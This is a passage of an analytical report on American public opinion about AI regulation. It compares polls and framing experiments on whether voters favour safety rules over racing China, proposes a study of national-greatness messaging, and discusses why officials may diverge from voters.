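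Politico's September poll is the best evidence that the race argument persuades people. In it, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. These answers can be consistent. Someone who expects China to build the same dangerous system anyway would see little benefit in an American slowdown, which is the futility argument David Sacks made in 2025. Others may have thought the possibility was real but very small. When AP and NORC polled adults later that month without mentioning that the country might fall behind, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 54 percent of Republicans.

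MAGA voters, who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, are probably the voters most receptive to talk of national greatness. Yet in the May poll, even they divided evenly between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Among all Trump voters, only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that "no regulation is the optimal outcome".

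In Gallup's survey, 80 percent of people wanted to keep safety rules, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent must have held both views. This is more convincing because the survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen America's position against its rivals and had no obvious interest in showing that voters would accept slower progress. But Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds less disruptive than writing new ones, and did not say which rules it meant.

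### How wording moves the answers

In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, the cautious option was partly a security measure, because it meant keeping companies from releasing tools that terrorists or hostile countries could use against Americans. A China hawk could choose it without caring about AI safety in any other sense. The institute also asked whether the country should use its advantage to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, or should build one as fast as possible to outpace China. Restrictions still led, 50 percent to 23 percent, but over a quarter of respondents chose neither.

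Poll sponsors can get very different results when they ask about state AI laws. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 and found that 75 percent wanted a single national policy on AI development (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of 1,007 likely voters would bar states from regulating AI. Both results may be accurate, because a voter can favor one national rule and still object to abolishing state rules before it exists. Half of the institute's respondents wanted states to act until Congress passes federal rules.

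TechNet also asked voters whether they were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, "potentially threatening America's long-term global security", and 69 percent said they were. The question itself mentioned a threat, which gave even respondents who had never thought about the subject a reason to say yes.

AI safety advocates also use patriotic wording. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Republican voters that Trump could "force" China to accept American rules on AI. It also asked whether they supported independent audits to verify that companies' systems were secure and did not "pose major national security risks", and 85 percent did. Another question offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines and government approval before release. Half chose the review and 41 percent chose approval. Anyone who wanted less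 regulation could only answer "neither", so these figures don't measure how many Republicans would prefer light rules.

Security language may win less public support for a safety measure than its advocates expect. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 78 percent for mandatory standards, when the alternative was no regulation, to 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models. Among both Republicans and Democrats, 72 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported national-security testing.

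The security version was less popular with both parties, though Democrats liked it least. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two proposals also differ in who would do the testing, and the institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels. But restating a safety objection as a security problem may help mostly with officials, since Republican voters already supported the plain version.

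### What experiments have found

A pollster who compares two questions can't tell which difference in wording mattered. In an experiment, researchers give people different messages at random, so any later difference in opinion is probably due to the message.

One early experiment dealt with the race argument directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, describes how researchers told every respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read nothing more. Others read one of three short news articles:

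- a nationalist one, in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- one on the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- one that also warned of war, but in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

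The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. Only the warning of war that included a quotation from Musk clearly changed opinion, cutting agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The version quoting Hawking did not have the same effect, so the details or the messenger evidently mattered. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. If they had seen a strict choice, those who accepted one statement would have tended to reject the other, but the answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

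These results are weak evidence that nationalist messages fail to persuade. Even the comparison group was told about an arms race, so the study tested what a nationalist article adds for people who have already heard the race frame. It also asked about weapons and cooperation, not safety rules, and was conducted when few people had used a chatbot.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, found a larger shift. It asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while half still wanted limits. But people who have just read about a threat can guess what the pollster expects, and the poll had no comparison group that answered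 twice without the message to show how much of the shift to discount.

A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication*, tested general arguments for and against AI. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. All of them read a definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks, covering jobs, health care, education and public safety. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

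The article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI by 0.40 points, and the one on risks lowered them by 0.80. Views on regulation changed less: reading about risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, a small but statistically significant effect, and reading about benefits did not significantly lower it. People who became more hopeful about AI apparently still wanted the government to regulate it. However, the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group read no article, so the groups may have differed slightly in how attentive they were.

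This finding concerns one part of the national-greatness framing, the promise that AI will bring prosperity. It doesn't show how people respond when a speaker also invokes a rival and a patriotic duty.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a different kind of experiment, a conjoint. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

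Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. The gap is much smaller than in the polls above, partly because respondents also weighed who would make the rules and because some pairs offered two plans with the same aim. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety but no clear preference between national and international rules. Similarly, Fox News (2026) found voters divided 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

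The plans in the conjoint experiment did not mention China, so respondents weighed innovation against safety without the race frame. Rivalry can matter more when the subject is weapons. In its 2025 survey, Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depended on whether other nations developed them first.

### A test of national-greatness language

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned Americans to receive a national-greatness message and then measured their support for a safety rule. The nearest attempts mix such a message with other arguments. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* describes one message that combined local jobs, economic growth and the need to "stay competitive with countries like China". If a message like this persuades people, it may be because of the jobs.

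A better study would separate the appeal to greatness from the mention of China. One group would read that leading in AI is a test of the nation and a patriotic duty. A second would read that the United States is in a race with China. A third would read both messages, and a fourth a neutral description of AI. All four groups would then consider the same proposal, such as a two-month government test before a company may release a frontier model.

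Respondents would say whether they support the proposal. They would also read about an engineer who wants to delay a release, and say whether officials should hear her, whether she is loyal to the country, and whether she or the company should have to prove their case. These answers would show whether the framing makes an objection seem less legitimate, which could happen even if support for the proposal stayed the same.

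If 75 percent of people support the test after reading the neutral text, the study would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 70 percent. Researchers should also vary the speaker, because Republicans who read a message from Trump may be responding to him rather than to the argument. Voters hear this language repeatedly, but an experiment usually exposes them to it once, so researchers could interview participants again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasts.

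### Why officials may act on the framing anyway

Voters who disagree with a policy can only punish the people responsible if they care enough and have another party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well, and those who chose a party were almost evenly divided. The Apollo programme similarly went ahead although many Americans thought it cost too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers concluded in 2026 that concern about AI is bipartisan and that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

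A president may also pay more attention to his most loyal supporters than to the average voter. An even split among MAGA voters gives Trump more freedom to favour speed than national opinion alone would.

Companies have more to gain or lose from a particular rule than most voters do, and they lobby the officials who decide it. Alexandr Wang's 2025 newspaper advertisement to Trump linked to a five-point plan for winning the race, as Transformer noted. In securitization theory, the president was the audience Wang needed to convince. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's order against state AI laws gave the industry one of the main things it wanted, against the preference of voters and of his own party's elected leaders. Politico reported, however, that political committees both for and against regulation were spending millions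 on the midterms.

Officials can also have good reason to disagree with the public. They see classified intelligence about China, and pollsters rarely tell respondents how likely a loss is or how large it would be, both of which the decision rule requires. An official who believes the lead is worth more than voters realise may be right to act on that belief. But that official is relying on their own judgement and can't claim on that basis that the public has rejected safety rules.

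Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, pointed to a similar disconnect between voters and people in power. A coalition of artists' groups that wants protection from AI sponsored the survey and had a stake in the result. Lundgren and Tallberg offer more neutral evidence. In their experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Legislators and their staff often come from this group, so they may be more receptive to arguments for speed. But the finding pools respondents from seven countries, and probably few of them were legislators.

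Direct evidence on Congress is scarce. Members' votes and speeches also reflect party discipline, donors and the wishes of their states, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of the AI-race argument. Researchers surveyed US local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, and a majority supported government oversight of AI. Those officials don't make foreign policy, so their answers are a poor guide to how senators respond when a witness mentions China.
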